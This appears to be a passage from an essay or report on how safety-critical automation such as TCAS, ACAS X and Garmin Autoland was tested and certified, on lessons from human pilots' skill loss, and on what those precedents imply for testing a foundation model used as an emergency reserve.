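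risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

Suppose a million simulated encounters lead to 2,000 near collisions without the system and 200 with it, to use invented figures. The risk ratio is 0.1. If 50 of those 200 happened only because the system ordered a climb or descent, comparing the two runs would show this, because the same encounters were harmless without the system. Few fleet records could distinguish those 50 from the 150 that the system failed to prevent.

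For ACAS X, the newer system, designers assigned penalties to collisions and to needless alerts, and a computer worked out the best advice for each combination of distance, speed and altitude. The aircraft looks up this advice in a table. Researchers also tested this system with encounter models. To find its weaknesses, they developed adaptive stress testing, the search for likely failures that Warner and colleagues later tried on trucks.

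Near collisions between aircraft are rare, but they are made up of climbs and turns, which appear in every radar track. A computer can therefore combine recordings of safe flights into realistic near collisions. This method doesn't work for a scene such as a burning car with a crowd around it, because recordings of ordinary traffic don't contain the parts needed to build it.

These simulations are weakest at modelling how people respond. They often assume that pilots start to obey within about five seconds. Over Überlingen in Germany in July 2002, TCAS issued compatible instructions to two crews, one to climb and the other to descend. The crew instructed to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

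### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin's Autoland is the closest of these systems to a model held in reserve, because it takes over the whole aircraft and chooses where to go. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if, for example, the cabin loses pressure and nobody intervenes. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) explains that Autoland ranks airports within 200 nautical miles, flies to one, lands and brakes to a stop, announcing its plans by radio. After an automatic start, the crew has two minutes to cancel before Autoland takes control.

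The notice also lists the system's limits: it doesn't detect other aircraft, doesn't follow TCAS commands, and will land on a blocked runway instead of going around for another try. These limits are serious, but air traffic controllers know them in advance and can clear the runway.

Certification in 2020 involved analysis, ground tests and flight tests of each subsystem, such as the flaps and landing gear, alone and in combination. Garmin's Conor McDougall told Stones, in *‘The greatest achievement will be the lives saved’*, that each of the first aircraft makers also had to demonstrate a complete emergency landing, with the radio calls, at an agreed place. Avionics News (2021) reported that testing before certification included thousands of flight hours and even more landings. Garmin could collect so many hours and landings because, for the software, landing with an unconscious pilot is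 much the same as landing with a healthy test pilot whose hands are off the controls.

Regulators also accepted lower reliability than they require of airliners' automatic landing systems. Garmin's Phil Straub told The Air Current that a flight that has lost its pilots is unlikely to end well, so even a less reliable system would save lives. Neither Garmin nor the FAA, the American regulator, would say which requirements were relaxed. A Garmin spokeswoman quoted by Aerospace America said a version for routine landings would be "much tougher" to certify.

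The first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure as it climbed out of Aspen, Colorado, and the system took over and landed it safely near Denver. A radio message gave the reason as "pilot incapacitation", and ABC News at first reported the same. Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland in 1st use*, give the corrected account that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and chosen to leave the system on. The FAA confirmed the activation and opened an investigation, but the description of the pilots' condition comes from the aircraft's operator.

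In *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, Daleo (2026) reported in October 2026 that this was still the only recorded activation outside testing. One success in one activation rules out only failure probabilities above 95%, so almost all the evidence for Autoland still comes from the test landings.

The flight also wasn't the kind of emergency that had justified the lower standard. Suppose Autoland fails on 1% of landings. If nobody aboard can fly, the alternative is almost certain death, and the system saves 99 flights in 100. If the pilots are awake and would crash only once in 1,000 such emergencies, leaving the system on makes a crash ten times as likely. Similarly, designers who argue that a reserve model only has to beat a bad fallback also have to show that the trigger calls the model only when the fallback is that bad.

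### The people who take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people poorly prepared to step in when it fails. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who gets little practice at controlling the machine by hand. The operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill. People are also bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

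Later experiments support only part of this. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and noticing failed instruments. Skill loss seems to affect manual control less than judgement, which matters most in an emergency.

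Simulator training helps, but the skills it teaches may not fully carry over to unexpected events. Casner and colleagues studied 18 airline pilots in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). The pilots responded well to stalls, wind shear and engine failures when these came up the way they did in training. When the same events came as a surprise, the pilots' responses were slower and varied much more.

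Air France Flight 447 is the best-known example. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was flying normally and needed only to be held steady. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. The crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

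The French accident investigators' final report (2012) noted that the two co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, so they may never have had the skill, rather than losing it through disuse. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to accept, so it could start again just as a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had met the same sensor fault and kept control, so the crash doesn't show how often pilots fail at this task. The FAA now requires airline pilots to practise handling stalls and unreliable speed readings in simulators, which serves as a kind of proof test for the pilots.

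A foundation model doesn't lose skill through disuse, because its parameters are the same after a year without a call, and developers can train it on a thousand simulated emergencies overnight. But Bainbridge also pointed out that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so operators need general strategies as well as drilled responses. Designers hope a foundation model's broad training will supply those strategies. The cockpit tests by Yuan and colleagues, in which several models closed the cowl flap for the same plausible but wrong reason, show how such general knowledge can fail.

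The irony also applies to whoever supervises the model. The harbour vessel's operator can take over by joystick, but if the model usually handles emergencies, the operator will have even less practice than the model's designers expected. Remote assistance staff for robotaxis get more practice because they answer questions every day.

### What carries over to a foundation model

| | Sizewell B software | TCAS and ACAS X | Garmin Autoland | Airline pilot | Foundation model in reserve |
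|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded input | Listed plant measurements | Positions and movements of aircraft | Flight data, maps and weather | No | No; a camera image can show anything |
| Written specification | Limits for each measurement | Yes | Yes, with listed limitations | Procedures for foreseen emergencies | Only for foreseen emergencies |
| Repeatable behaviour | Yes | Yes, but pilots vary | Yes | No | Can vary between calls and versions |
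| Known mix of demands | Estimated from analysis of reactor faults | Estimated from radar data | Landings well known, emergencies less so | Partly | Mostly unknown |
| Practice or proof testing | Simulated accidents | Simulated encounters | Real landings on request | Regular simulator sessions | Cheap to run but hard to make realistic |

Proof testing of the equipment transfers almost unchanged, and an operator could do it every day. The operator can also freeze the software if it runs its own copy of the model, but not if it relies on a cloud model that the supplier updates.

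Encounter models can be used for the parts of an emergency that involve movement. Harbour tracking data could show how often and how fast boats cross ahead of the vessel, which would allow realistic tests of whether an escape path is clear. The data would not show how often a flag means there are divers below.

Engineers can remove most of the randomness from a model's answers, so that the same image nearly always gets the same response. This repeatability helps less in practice, because no two real fires produce the same image. If the Sizewell software triggers a shutdown at a certain pressure, engineers can tell from its code that it will also do so at every more dangerous pressure. But a model that recognises a fire at noon may miss it at dusk, and its parameters contain no rule that an engineer could read to check.

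The loss of code analysis is therefore the most serious difference. Suppose an assessor wants to claim a failure probability below one in 1,000 for software built to a goal of one in 10,000. If reviewing the design has made the assessor 90% confident that the software meets the goal, then by the conservative Bayesian formula, 830 tests without a failure are enough for 95% confidence in the claim. At 10% confidence, the assessor needs about 5,700. A foundation model has no design that anyone can check line by line, so it needs more tests than the reactor software did, and each test is harder to make realistic.

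Pilot licensing isn't a better precedent, even though nobody can read a pilot's brain either. Examiners accept a few hours in a simulator because they have decades of experience of how people who pass go on to fly. That experience doesn't apply to language models. In the cockpit tests, two models that did equally well on aviation questions differed greatly in how they handled emergencies.

Engineers could regain much of the older systems' testability by giving the model a narrower job, such as reporting whether an image shows a fire, but a model limited to that job would not help in emergencies that nobody had listed in advance.
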